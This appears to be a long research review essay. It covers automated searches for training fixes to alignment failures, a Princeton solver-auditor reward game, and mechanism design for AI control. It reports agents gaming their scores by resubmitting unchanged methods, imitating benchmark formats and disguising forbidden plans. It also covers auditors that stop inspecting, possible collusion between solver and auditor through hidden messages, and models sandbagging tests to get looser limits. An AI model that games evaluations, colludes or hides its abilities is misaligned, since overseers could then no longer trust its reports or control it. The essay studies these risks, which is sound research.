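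| Method and target | Gemini: efficiency | Gemini: worst-off player | Sonnet: efficiency | Sonnet: worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed starting point | 1.93 | −159 | 0.86 | −151 |
| GEPA, efficiency | 1.34 | −149 | 1.04 | −164 |
| GEPA, worst-off player | 1.76 | 143 | −0.63 | −147 |
| Coding agent, efficiency | 3.20 | −211 | 3.12 | −196 |
| Coding agent, worst-off player | 3.16 | 290 | 2.57 | 179 |

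The coding agent raised efficiency to between 3.1 and 3.2 with both inner models, although Sonnet had started far behind. In Gathering, it raised efficiency from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet. Changing only the instructions raised efficiency much less. In one GEPA run aimed at helping the worst-off player, every player cleaned and nobody ate, so they all had equally heavy losses.

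An efficiency of 3.20 in Cleanup works out at 320 points per player, yet the worst-off player lost 211. The programs behind these scores made the same players do the cleaning throughout the game. When the target was the worst-off player's total, all four runs produced an explicit fairness rule, and none of the four efficiency runs did. In three of the four, players took turns. In one of these programs, player i cleans at step t if

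(i + ⌊t/50⌋) mod 10 < 2,

where ⌊t/50⌋ is the number of complete 50-step periods so far. Two players are on duty at any time, and each serves for 4 of the 20 periods. In the remaining run, all ten players cleaned together when waste covered more than 22 per cent of the river and went back to collecting apples when it fell below 8 per cent.

Aiming for fairness instead of efficiency lowered efficiency by about 1 per cent with Gemini and 18 per cent with Sonnet. But with Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, it raised efficiency from 0.87 to 1.71. Gallego suggests that the fairness target led the search to forms of coordination it would otherwise have missed. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference may be chance.

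The experiment shows that changing the stated objective reliably changed the kind of rule the coding agent wrote. Gallego's conclusion that the agent learned the link between rotation and fairness from the scores is too strong. The agent's instructions never mentioned taking turns, but they defined the target as the return of the worst-off player and described a policy that maximises it as just. A model with that definition and a general knowledge of human affairs could have thought of taking turns before it saw any scores.

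The agent kept 47 edits and discarded 46. It kept any edit that increased J, and J could be very noisy. In one case the same files scored 295 on one set of starting conditions and 100 on another, and the agent responded by increasing the number of test games from 5 to 12. Some of the gain in the best scores is probably luck, because the final scores come from the same games used to choose which edits to keep. Luck can't explain all of it, because the average over all the programs written in each round rose nearly as much. Gallego also read the final files from all 12 runs and found no sign that the agent had cheated the scoring.

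A more serious limitation is that one program controls all the players, so none of them can skip a turn on the cleaning rota. In a real social dilemma, a self-interested player would gain by leaving the cleaning to others, so the rota would need enforcement or payment. Gallego acknowledges that the results solve a coordination problem and are not equilibria among self-interested agents. The inner model isn't strategic either, because it follows its instructions and has no separate objective. The study therefore shows that a language model can design good rules for cooperative participants, which is easier than designing the taxes and auctions that learning agents tried to exploit.

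### Searching for fixes to alignment failures

An outer loop can also search over training methods meant to make a model trustworthy. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that automatically fine-tunes models to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) described agents that look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic, these agents did better than human researchers.

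A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten faults in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
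|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
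| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also based on Claude, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text from a stronger model. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it.

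The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the program calculated

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and then took the geometric mean. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is only 20 per cent. A benchmark with no improvement brings the whole score down to zero. This makes it hard to do well by fixing only the symptoms that one benchmark measures.

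The agents' best method against deception addressed the model's tendency to accept false statements in documents. For example, the model can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but may answer Sydney if a document says so. Training it to ignore such statements could teach it to contradict everything it reads. The agent therefore paired examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, and trained the model to affirm the true statements and correct the false ones. It also added exercises in following harmless formatting instructions so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore instructions in general.

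Agents working on the same failure mostly settled on one approach from the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues tried to force more variety by accepting only proposals that another model judged surprising. The result was much safer than the original fix in a test for power seeking, but worse for sycophancy.

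They also tested whether the training data or the training objective mattered more, with one run per condition. The objective is the formula that training optimises, so it plays a similar role to a reward function. Agents working on sycophancy closed 4.5 per cent of the gap when they could use any permitted data but only the standard objective, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers. This rose to 18.7 per cent when the objective could also teach a model to match the probabilities of a better-behaved version of itself, and to 26.4 per cent with no restrictions on the method.

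### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

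Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison between humans and agents, because the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and humans 20 per cent, but these figures compare the average of the agents' best results with the average human idea. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one, which used much the same approach.

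Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. People still strongly influenced the outcome, because they wrote the papers the agents read and chose the benchmarks that defined success. If nobody knows how to measure a failure, the agents would have no score to improve.

### Held-out tests and side effects

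Each failure had one benchmark that the agents never saw. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untreated model on this hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The search had to use several benchmarks. When a team of agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, it closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 12 per cent because the model got worse. Three teams that each used a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem.

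The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model writes conversations that might draw out bad behaviour from another. This is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, because they had used that benchmark to choose the methods for the audit. The treated models did better than the untreated ones in almost every comparison, but sometimes by much less than the benchmarks suggested. On a scale where 10 is worst and 1 is best, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28 per cent of the way to a perfect score, although the method had closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner, so benchmark gains beyond that point may have achieved little.

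The search rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, school-level mathematics or the ability to follow precise instructions. All ten winning methods passed this check, yet all ten models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check used only 200 instruction prompts and couldn't reliably detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

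A model can also appear safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches that tackled ten kinds of failure at once in larger models, and rejected methods that increased unnecessary refusals. In the search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method scored 48.0 but was rejected because the model refused too much. Without the refusal check, the search would have selected that method and produced a much less helpful model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the refusal check.

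A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a winning method, though one lucky resubmission reached the top three. The agents were easier to catch because they often stated their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

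In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it used around 2,400 training examples to close 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The search used the same kind of audit to choose the best attempt, which probably inflates the result. The audit also covered only ten failures, so it can't show that the two models are equally well aligned in other respects.

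## Searching for rewards that keep a model and its auditor honest

Anthropic's agents looked for ways to correct a model that was judged by fixed tests. But an auditor can be a trained model too, and poor rewards may teach it to stop checking. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Princeton trained a model and its auditor together, and used a bandit algorithm to search for rewards under which both do their jobs. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a search over incentives can keep AI agents faithful to a principal.

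### Crime, punishment and inspectors

The Princeton researchers start from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Suppose illegal parking saves a driver $5 and the fine is $60. If wardens catch one offender in 20, the expected fine is $3, so she parks illegally. Doubling either the fine or the chance of being caught raises the expected fine to $6, so she parks legally.

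This calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but that chance depends on wardens, who have incentives too. If wardens earn a bonus for each ticket and every driver starts to park legally, they no longer have a reason to patrol. Once they stop, illegal parking becomes worthwhile again. In 1974, Becker and George Stigler argued that enforcers need rewards large enough to make colluding with offenders unprofitable.

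A language model may similarly earn a higher reward in training for a persuasive wrong answer than for admitting that it doesn't know. Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to do whatever training makes it more likely to do. They don't claim that the model thinks about its rewards as Becker's offender does. Their rewards change the models' weights, so it doesn't matter here that models respond little to payoffs promised in a prompt.

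### The solver and the auditor

The game has two players. The solver produces an answer, which is aligned (what the principal wants) with probability p. The auditor inspects the answer with probability q. In the simplest version, an inspection always reveals the truth. The players receive these rewards:

- The solver gets r_A if an inspection finds its answer aligned or if there is no inspection. It gets a lower reward, r_M, if an inspection finds the answer misaligned.
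- The solver also gains Ω from a misaligned answer, whether or not there is an inspection. Ω represents any pressure towards misbehaviour from the rest of its training, such as human raters who prefer confident answers.
- The auditor gets r_catch for catching a misaligned answer and loses r_fp for inspecting an aligned one, which counts as a false accusation. Each inspection also costs it r_audit.

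By switching from misaligned to aligned answers, the solver changes its expected payoff by

q(r_A − r_M) − Ω.

The first term is the punishment it avoids and the second is the gain it gives up. By inspecting an answer, the auditor changes its own expected payoff by

(1 − p)r_catch − p·r_fp − r_audit.

At an equilibrium where both players vary their behaviour, neither can prefer one option to the other, so both expressions must equal zero. Solving them gives

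p = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

q = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.2, r_fp is 0.6, Ω is 0.5 and the gap between r_A and r_M is 2. Then p is 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 and q is 0.5/2 = 0.25. The table shows what happens when the principal changes one reward at a time.

| Change | Aligned answers | Answers inspected | Misaligned answers that escape inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
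| None | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Penalty gap raised from 2 to 5 | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Reward for a catch raised from 1 to 4 | 83% | 25% | 13% |

A heavier penalty for the solver doesn't make it more honest. Less frequent inspection is then enough to deter the solver, so the auditor inspects less and more misaligned answers go undetected. The share of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, because it has to be the share at which the auditor does equally well whether or not it inspects.

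Political scientists know this result as the paradox of penalties, after work by George Tsebelis around 1990. Agarwal and colleagues don't present the formula as new, and they point out that people don't follow it exactly. In laboratory experiments, heavier punishments did reduce inspection, but they affected offenders more than the formula predicts. Models in training might not follow it either.

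### Why the rewards change over time

If inspections are expensive, the principal would most like the solver to be honest without them. With the numbers above, that can't last:

1. When nobody inspects, a misaligned answer gains the solver 0.5 at no risk, so it stops being honest.
2. When every answer is misaligned, each inspection earns the auditor 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it starts inspecting.
3. When the auditor inspects everything, a misaligned answer costs the solver 2 and gains it only 0.5, so it becomes honest again.
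4. When every answer is aligned, each inspection costs the auditor 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so it stops.

The players are then back where they started. The mixed equilibrium would end this cycle in principle, but earlier theoretical work showed that learning agents may keep circling such an equilibrium without settling on it.

In theory, a principal could also use fixed rewards to place the equilibrium very close to the ideal. With r_catch at 79.4 and a penalty gap of 50, 99 per cent of answers would be aligned and the auditor would inspect 1 per cent. But the auditor would then catch a misaligned answer only once in every 10,000 answers, so training would have very few catches to learn from. The equilibrium would also be no more stable than before.

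Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the rewards should change as the agents learn. Training alters a model gradually, so a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold the agents near honest work with few inspections, even though that state isn't an equilibrium. The controller would have to correct the agents when they drift. In the main experiment, it received only a single score for each set of rewards it tried, with no separate information such as how often the auditor was inspecting.

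### The search

The researchers first tried the idea on two very small neural networks, a solver and an auditor. The solver received a noisy estimate of its chance of success on a task and chose whether to attempt the task. The auditor chose whether to flag the attempt as wrong. Several bandit algorithms ended up with similar results, but Thompson sampling reached them early, so the researchers used a version of it for language models.

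In the main experiment, the solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either stays silent or writes one test that a correct program should pass and this one should fail. The benchmark's tests determine whether the program is correct.

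The researchers chose a value for each outcome, and the average value is the search's score.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, caught by the auditor | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Answer cut off before the end | 0 |
| Correct program, wrongly flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, missed by the auditor | −1.0 |

The candidates are eight reward profiles, also written by hand. All eight give the solver a reward of 1 for a correct program. The next table shows their main differences.

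| Profile | Solver abstains | Solver's error caught | Solver's error missed | Auditor catches error | Auditor silent about error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Medium abstention | 0.20 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| High abstention | 0.55 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Strict on the solver | 0.10 | −1.8 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lenient on the solver | 0.10 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0 |
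| Audit-seeking | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 1.70 | −0.20 |
| Averse to false alarms | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for silent failures | 0.10 | −1.0 | −0.55 | 1.00 | −0.35 |

The auditor also loses points for false alarms, for invalid tests and, in most profiles, for tests that fail to expose an error. In the default profile these penalties are 1, 2 and 0.15.

The search ran for 80 rounds, each with five steps:

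1. The controller chooses one of the eight profiles.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps under that profile while the auditor stays fixed.
3. The auditor trains for 75 steps under the same profile while the solver stays fixed.
4. The pair works on problems kept out of training, which gives a score.
5. The controller updates its estimate of the profile, and the next round begins with the models as they now are.

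Step 5 of the search differs from Eureka, which trains a new agent for every candidate reward. In the search, each profile acts on models that earlier profiles have shaped, so the same profile may score differently in round 5 and round 60.

To allow for this, the controller multiplies the weight of every old score by 0.9 each round, so after ten rounds a score counts for about a third as much as a new one. For each profile, the controller draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the profile's weighted average score, and it picks the profile with the highest draw. The curve is wider for profiles with little recent data, so they still have a chance of being picked.

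The length of the rounds matters as well. With about the same total training, 40 rounds of double length led to a better final pair than 80 rounds, and 160 short rounds led to a worse one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that frequent changes left the models too little time to adapt to a profile before the controller scored it. They tried each schedule only once.

### Results on coding problems

The researchers compared the search with three kinds of training under fixed rewards, using the same number of training steps for each:

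- **Solver only:** The solver trains without an auditor and earns 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else.
- **Fixed binary:** Both models train, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no penalties.
- **Fixed default:** Both models train under the default profile throughout.

On 200 validation problems, with eight answers to each, 61.9% of answers were wrong programs before training. The search reduced this to 28.6%. The three baselines left it almost unchanged, at between 59.8% and 62.2%.

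The researchers then tested the solvers on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark drawn from recent programming contests. Wrong programs made up 56.75 per cent of the answers after the search and 84 per cent under fixed-binary training, a relative reduction of 32 per cent. The solver from the search also had the highest proportion of correct programs among those it attempted. But it abstained much more often and solved fewer problems overall than the fixed-binary solver, and its average value was lower than even the untrained model's.

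In his forum post about the work, *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* (Hazan, 2026), Elad Hazan, one of the four researchers, gives 32 per cent as the reduction on the validation problems. In the paper, 32 per cent is the reduction on LiveCodeBench, and the reduction on the validation problems is 52 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low value on LiveCodeBench to the solver's tendency to abstain, which it had learned on a different mix of problems. But abstaining can't have prevented many correct answers, because when the researchers blocked the solver from doing so, it failed on 99 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems it would otherwise have declined.

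The value table may be another reason. A wrong program counts for 0.5 if the auditor catches it, but an abstention counts for only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than about 73 per cent of a solver's errors, the solver gets a higher value by guessing at a hopeless problem than by declining it. The auditor from the search may also have missed more of the errors that remained.

A solver that always wrote broken code could score 0.5 if its auditor always caught it. The final pair from the search scored only 0.213 in one test on the validation problems, and a solver that abstained every time would have scored 0.1. The eight profiles wouldn't teach a solver to write broken code, since all of them penalise it for errors that the auditor catches. But a search that could set the rewards freely might raise the score by rewarding the solver for errors that a good auditor would catch. The researchers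 describe their score values as one possible ordering of preferences, and a principal who adopted the method would have to choose them carefully.

### What the models learned

The validation results improved mainly because the solver learned when to abstain. When the researchers made the trained solver answer every validation problem, 58 per cent of its programs were wrong, compared with 61.9 per cent of the answers it gave before training. On LiveCodeBench the figure was 85 per cent, the same as for the untrained model. The measurements aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the solver became only slightly better at programming, if at all.

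It was good at choosing when to abstain. On the validation problems it would have declined, 86 per cent of the programs it wrote were wrong. Together with the other figures, this implies that it abstained on about a third of the validation problems and gave up one correct program for every six wrong ones it avoided. A principal who suffers the consequences of undetected bugs might gladly accept that trade-off.

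The experiment measures whether a model recognises the limits of its own ability, whereas in the theory a misaligned answer can be a deliberate deception. A small model that writes a faulty program has usually made a mistake and has no hidden aim, so a model that produces fewer wrong programs isn't necessarily more honest. Training that helps a model recognise its limits may not prevent deliberate deception.

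The auditor contributed less than the solver. The researchers saved eight versions of each model during the search and tested all 64 pairings on the validation problems.

| Pair | Average value |
|---|---|
| Untrained solver, untrained auditor | −0.053 |
| Untrained solver, final auditor | 0.085 |
| Final solver, untrained auditor | 0.176 |
| Final solver, final auditor | 0.213 |
| Final solver, auditor from round 22 | 0.286 |

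On average, the auditor performed best about a quarter of the way through the search. Its tests also weren't much use for repairing programs. When the solver revised its work after reading them, it fixed 10 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. Under fixed-binary training, the same procedure fixed 15 and broke 4.

In the fixed-default run, the auditor stayed silent about 99.7 per cent of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the effect their theory predicts, in which the solver improves, errors become rarer, and looking for them is no longer worthwhile for the auditor. But about 60 per cent of that solver's answers to validation problems were still wrong at the end of training, so the auditor can hardly have run out of errors to catch.

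A simpler explanation is that the default profile never penalises the auditor for staying silent. Suppose every program the solver writes is wrong and, using invented figures, 30 per cent of the auditor's tests catch the error, 50 per cent miss it and 20 per cent are invalid. A test then earns 0.3 − 0.075 − 0.4 = −0.175 on average, so the auditor does better to stay silent even though every program is wrong. On this reading, the run is a good example of how rewards can destroy oversight, but it does little to show that honest behaviour destroys it.

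### How much did the search contribute?

The controller hardly favoured any profile and behaved much as if it were choosing at random. Over the 80 rounds it chose each profile between 8 and 11 times. Its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, a spread much smaller than the random part of its draws.

That leaves at least two explanations for the result. Changing the rewards may have helped even though the choices were close to random, perhaps by keeping the models from settling into bad strategies. Or the models may have responded to the average of the eight profiles, which, unlike the default, rewards abstaining more than an error the auditor misses. Under the default, the solver gets 0.1 for either, so it loses nothing by guessing when the auditor is silent. Averaged over the eight profiles, it gets about 0.17 for abstaining and about 0.01 for a missed error, so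 it does better to abstain when its chance of success is very low.

A run with the average profile held fixed, or one with profiles picked at random, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports neither. A reader of Hazan's post asked why the fixed-default baseline should be strong, and Hazan answered that it used the bandit algorithm's most popular profile. But in the run described in the paper, the controller chose the default profile 9 times, less often than six of the others.

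Training a solver alone with a penalty for wrong programs would also help. The benchmark's tests show whether each program is correct, so a designer can penalize errors without an auditor. The solver-only baseline had neither this penalty nor a reward for abstaining, so its training gave it no incentive to abstain.

Fixed rewards for abstaining are hard to get right, however. When Agarwal and colleagues gave the lone solver 0.1 for abstaining, it should still have attempted any problem it had more than a 10 per cent chance of solving. Instead it abstained on 97.5 per cent of the validation problems and on every problem in LiveCodeBench, which gave it a very low error rate but made it useless. Other researchers have seen the same collapse. The pair trained by the search avoided it, which counts in the method's favour, whatever the reason.

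The researchers also did only one run of each kind. Their margins of error cover the choice of problems but not random variation between training runs. The difference between 0.286 and 0.598 is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but smaller differences, such as those between schedules, could disappear in a second run.

The reader also suggested testing the theory by taking a pair that performs well, holding the rewards fixed and continuing to train. If the theory is right, the good behaviour should break down, and a controller that kept adjusting the rewards should prevent this. The paper doesn't run this test, so the case for changing rewards over time still depends mostly on the argument about circling.

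### Collusion

A solver and an auditor may both gain if the auditor keeps quiet. An offender can bribe an inspector with part of what he saves by escaping punishment, so heavier punishments let him afford larger bribes. Two models in training can't pay each other, but the sum of their rewards shows whether they would gain by acting as a team.

Under the default profile, when the auditor catches an error, the solver gets −1 and the auditor gets 1, for a combined reward of 0. If the auditor stays silent, the solver gets 0.1 and the auditor gets 0, so their combined reward is 0.1 higher. Silence about errors raises the combined reward in five of the eight profiles. The largest gain is 0.6, under the profile that is strict on the solver. Under the profile that penalises silent failures, silence lowers the combined reward by 0.9.

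Becker and Stigler's remedy was to pay the enforcer more. For the two models, a catch has to be worth more to the auditor than silence is worth to the solver. Silence is worth 1.1 to the solver under the default profile and 1.6 under the strict one. The audit-seeking profile meets this condition because it makes a catch worth 1.9 more to the auditor than silence.

The training procedure gave the models no direct reason to coordinate, because each learned only from its own reward while the other stayed fixed. More capable models might coordinate anyway. Agarwal and colleagues cite work showing that language models can exchange hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Even without coordination, an auditor may overlook its solver's errors, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

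The pairings in the earlier table are weak evidence against collusion. The final solver did well with auditors from many stages of training, so its success didn't depend on colluding with one particular auditor. But all the auditors came from the same run, and would probably have shared any way of colluding that developed early on. In another run, the researchers paired the solver with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter auditor, and the pair reached a value of 0.17. The researchers didn't test for collusion directly in any of these experiments.

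A principal could also use several auditors and call for a full review when enough of them object. But each auditor may then leave the work to the others or join in their false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding only the objections that help reach a correct verdict, but acknowledge that these can be hard to identify.

### When the judge can be wrong

Programs come with tests, but for most work the final verdict has to come from a human expert, a debate between models or some other fallible judge. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theory to such judges. They let ε be the probability that the solver's answer turns out the opposite of what it was aiming for. The judge condemns a misaligned answer with probability κ_tp and an aligned one with probability κ_fp. The equilibrium rate of inspection is then

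q = Ω / [(1 − 2ε)(κ_tp − κ_fp)(r_A − r_M)].

Suppose ε is 0.1, κ_tp is 0.8, κ_fp is 0.1, Ω is still 0.5 and the penalty gap is still 2. The auditor then has to inspect 45 per cent of answers to deter the solver, compared with 25 per cent when verdicts are always right.

A fallible judge also lets the auditor earn rewards for catches even when the solver always tries to be honest. With these figures, the judge condemns 17 per cent of such a solver's answers and is mistaken in just over half of those cases. If the reward for a catch is above about 4.1, with the other rewards unchanged, the auditor does best by inspecting everything. Honest work with constant inspection then becomes a stable outcome, but the principal pays for all the inspections and the auditor earns much of its reward from false accusations. There is also theoretical work on the best reward scheme when the monitor is weak.

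A different problem arises if the auditor stops flagging answers, as it did in the fixed-default run. Without tests, nobody would notice. The researchers propose sending the judge every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones, so the models can't tell in advance which answers the judge will see. If the judge finds an error that the auditor didn't flag, both models lose reward.

Random review ensures that the principal sees some errors, but it may not be enough to deter the solver. Suppose the auditor never flags anything and the judge reviews 5 per cent of answers. With the same error rates, the penalty gap would have to exceed about 18 for honesty to be the solver's better strategy, compared with 0.9 if the judge reviewed everything. The principal's estimates also become less reliable, because each reviewed unflagged answer represents 20. Agarwal and colleagues describe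 this scheme but haven't tested it.

Both the sample and the rewards depend on the judge being right often enough. The reader who questioned the baselines considered this the main weakness of the approach, arguing that many alignment methods already work well when a trustworthy check exists. Without one, the reader argued, a principal needs models that behave well when nobody can check, and that depends on how their training generalises. Hazan writes that a model's values are also very important, but he wants developers to design the rules around the model so that aligned behaviour is the stable outcome. His theory shows how difficult that is with fixed rewards, and in the experiment hidden tests supplied the correct verdict every time.

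## What reward schemes can and cannot achieve in theory

In theory, no fixed rewards could keep the Princeton solver honest once its auditor stopped inspecting, so no search could find them. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask more generally what behaviour a designer can get from AI agents without knowing what they want or can do. They prove results about simple models and run no experiments.

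### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

An agent's type, in this framework, consists of its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it has or will receive. The designer can only estimate how likely each type is. The agent and the mechanism interact in four steps:

1. The agent reports its type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action.
3. The agent learns more about the task.
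4. The agent acts, and gets its own payoff from the result plus the reward.

A reward of minus infinity amounts to a ban, so the framework covers permissions as well as payments.

A report can be any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, such as a test score or a record from a trial period. An agent that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test, is misreporting its type. An agent can also misreport without planning to, because training that penalises only detected misconduct leaves the misconduct that escapes detection.

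Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents can hide abilities but can't fake them. For example, an agent that can break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, but an agent that can't has no way to pass. The assumption holds only if agents can't cheat on the tests. It also doesn't rule out false claims about preferences, which any agent can make.

A version of the revelation principle still holds under this assumption, so the designer need only consider mechanisms under which agents report honestly and then follow the recommendation. Obedience matters because the agent acts after it reports. A dangerous agent might pose as a weak one, receive the loose rules meant for weak agents, and then use its full abilities. The rewards must make lying and disobeying unprofitable, both separately and together.

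### A test for whether rewards can work

Suppose a principal wants an agent to pass risky jobs to a human and do safe ones itself. Only the agent can tell which jobs are risky, so the principal can reward it for passing a job on but can't make the reward depend on the risk.

| | Agent's loss from passing on a risky job | Agent's loss from passing on a safe job | Rewards that work |
|---|---|---|---|
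| Agent A | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Agent B | 3 | 1 | none |

With a reward of 2, agent A gives up the risky jobs and keeps the safe ones, as the principal wants. Agent B is keener on risky work and needs a reward of at least 3 to give up a risky job, but a reward that large makes it give up the safe jobs too. No search over these rewards could make agent B give up only the risky jobs.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards for actions alone can support an assignment of actions to situations if and only if the agent cannot gain by swapping those actions among situations. The gain is measured by the total of the agent's own payoffs across situations, excluding rewards. Agent A passes this test because it loses 1 under its assignment and would lose 3 if it swapped, while Agent B fails because it loses 3 and would lose only 1 if it swapped. With more than two situations, the test covers every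 possible chain of swaps.

A similar test applies to reports, but it covers only the lies that agents are able to tell. If every type has a different level of ability and can imitate only weaker types, no chain of lies can lead back to the type where it started, so the behaviour always passes this test. The designer can then make honesty worthwhile by giving a large enough bonus for proving greater ability.

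Rewards can also achieve more with better measurement. If the principal could check afterwards which jobs had been risky, she could give agent B a reward of 3 for passing on only those jobs.

### When evaluations help

In the paper's model of sandbagging, each job has a right level of action, such as the amount of computing power it needs, that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows this level but wants to exceed it by a fixed bias b. The agent's capability is the highest level it can manage. The designer's loss is the square of the agent's error, and she can limit the agent only by setting a cap.

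A tighter cap prevents some excess but also leaves too little for the largest jobs. If the designer knew the agent's type, she would set the cap at 1 − b or the agent's capability, whichever is lower. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally common types of agent, with capabilities of 0.8 and 1.

| | Weaker agent's bias | Stronger agent's bias | Ideal caps (weaker, stronger) | Best achievable caps |
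|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Bias rises with capability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

When more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as she would with full information. The more capable agent gets the looser cap, so it has no reason to hide its ability, and the less capable agent can't pass the harder test required for that cap.

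When bias rises with capability, the ideal caps are tighter for more capable agents, so the stronger agent would fail the test on purpose to get a cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6. To prevent this, the designer must never give a looser cap for a lower score. The best schedule that meets this condition gives every agent the same cap, so she gains nothing by testing them. If bias first rises and then falls as capability increases, she can treat middling agents alike and give more freedom to those that prove very capable.

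The negative result depends on the designer being able to offer only caps. By the general test for reports, a bonus would solve the problem, because the weaker agent couldn't pass the harder test to claim it. The stronger agent loses about 0.1 in its own units by accepting a cap of 0.6 instead of 0.8, so any larger bonus would make honesty worthwhile. Bergemann and colleagues quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that tie a model's deployment to its test results, which is closer to the case where the designer can offer only permissions. A search restricted to permissions would miss the bonus solution.

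The bonus fails if the two agents are equally capable and differ only in bias. The tighter cap would cost the less biased agent only about 0.03, so it would take the bonus meant for the other. For this case the paper proves that, if biases aren't too large, no menu of permissions does better than a single cap of

1 − √(average squared bias),

which is again 0.71 for biases of 0.1 and 0.4. An agent whose bias is small on average but hard to predict may therefore need as tight a cap as one with a larger, known bias. Finding out more about an agent's bias is worth more when the average bias is low, because the agent then has more freedom to use well or badly.

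### Two agents that correct each other

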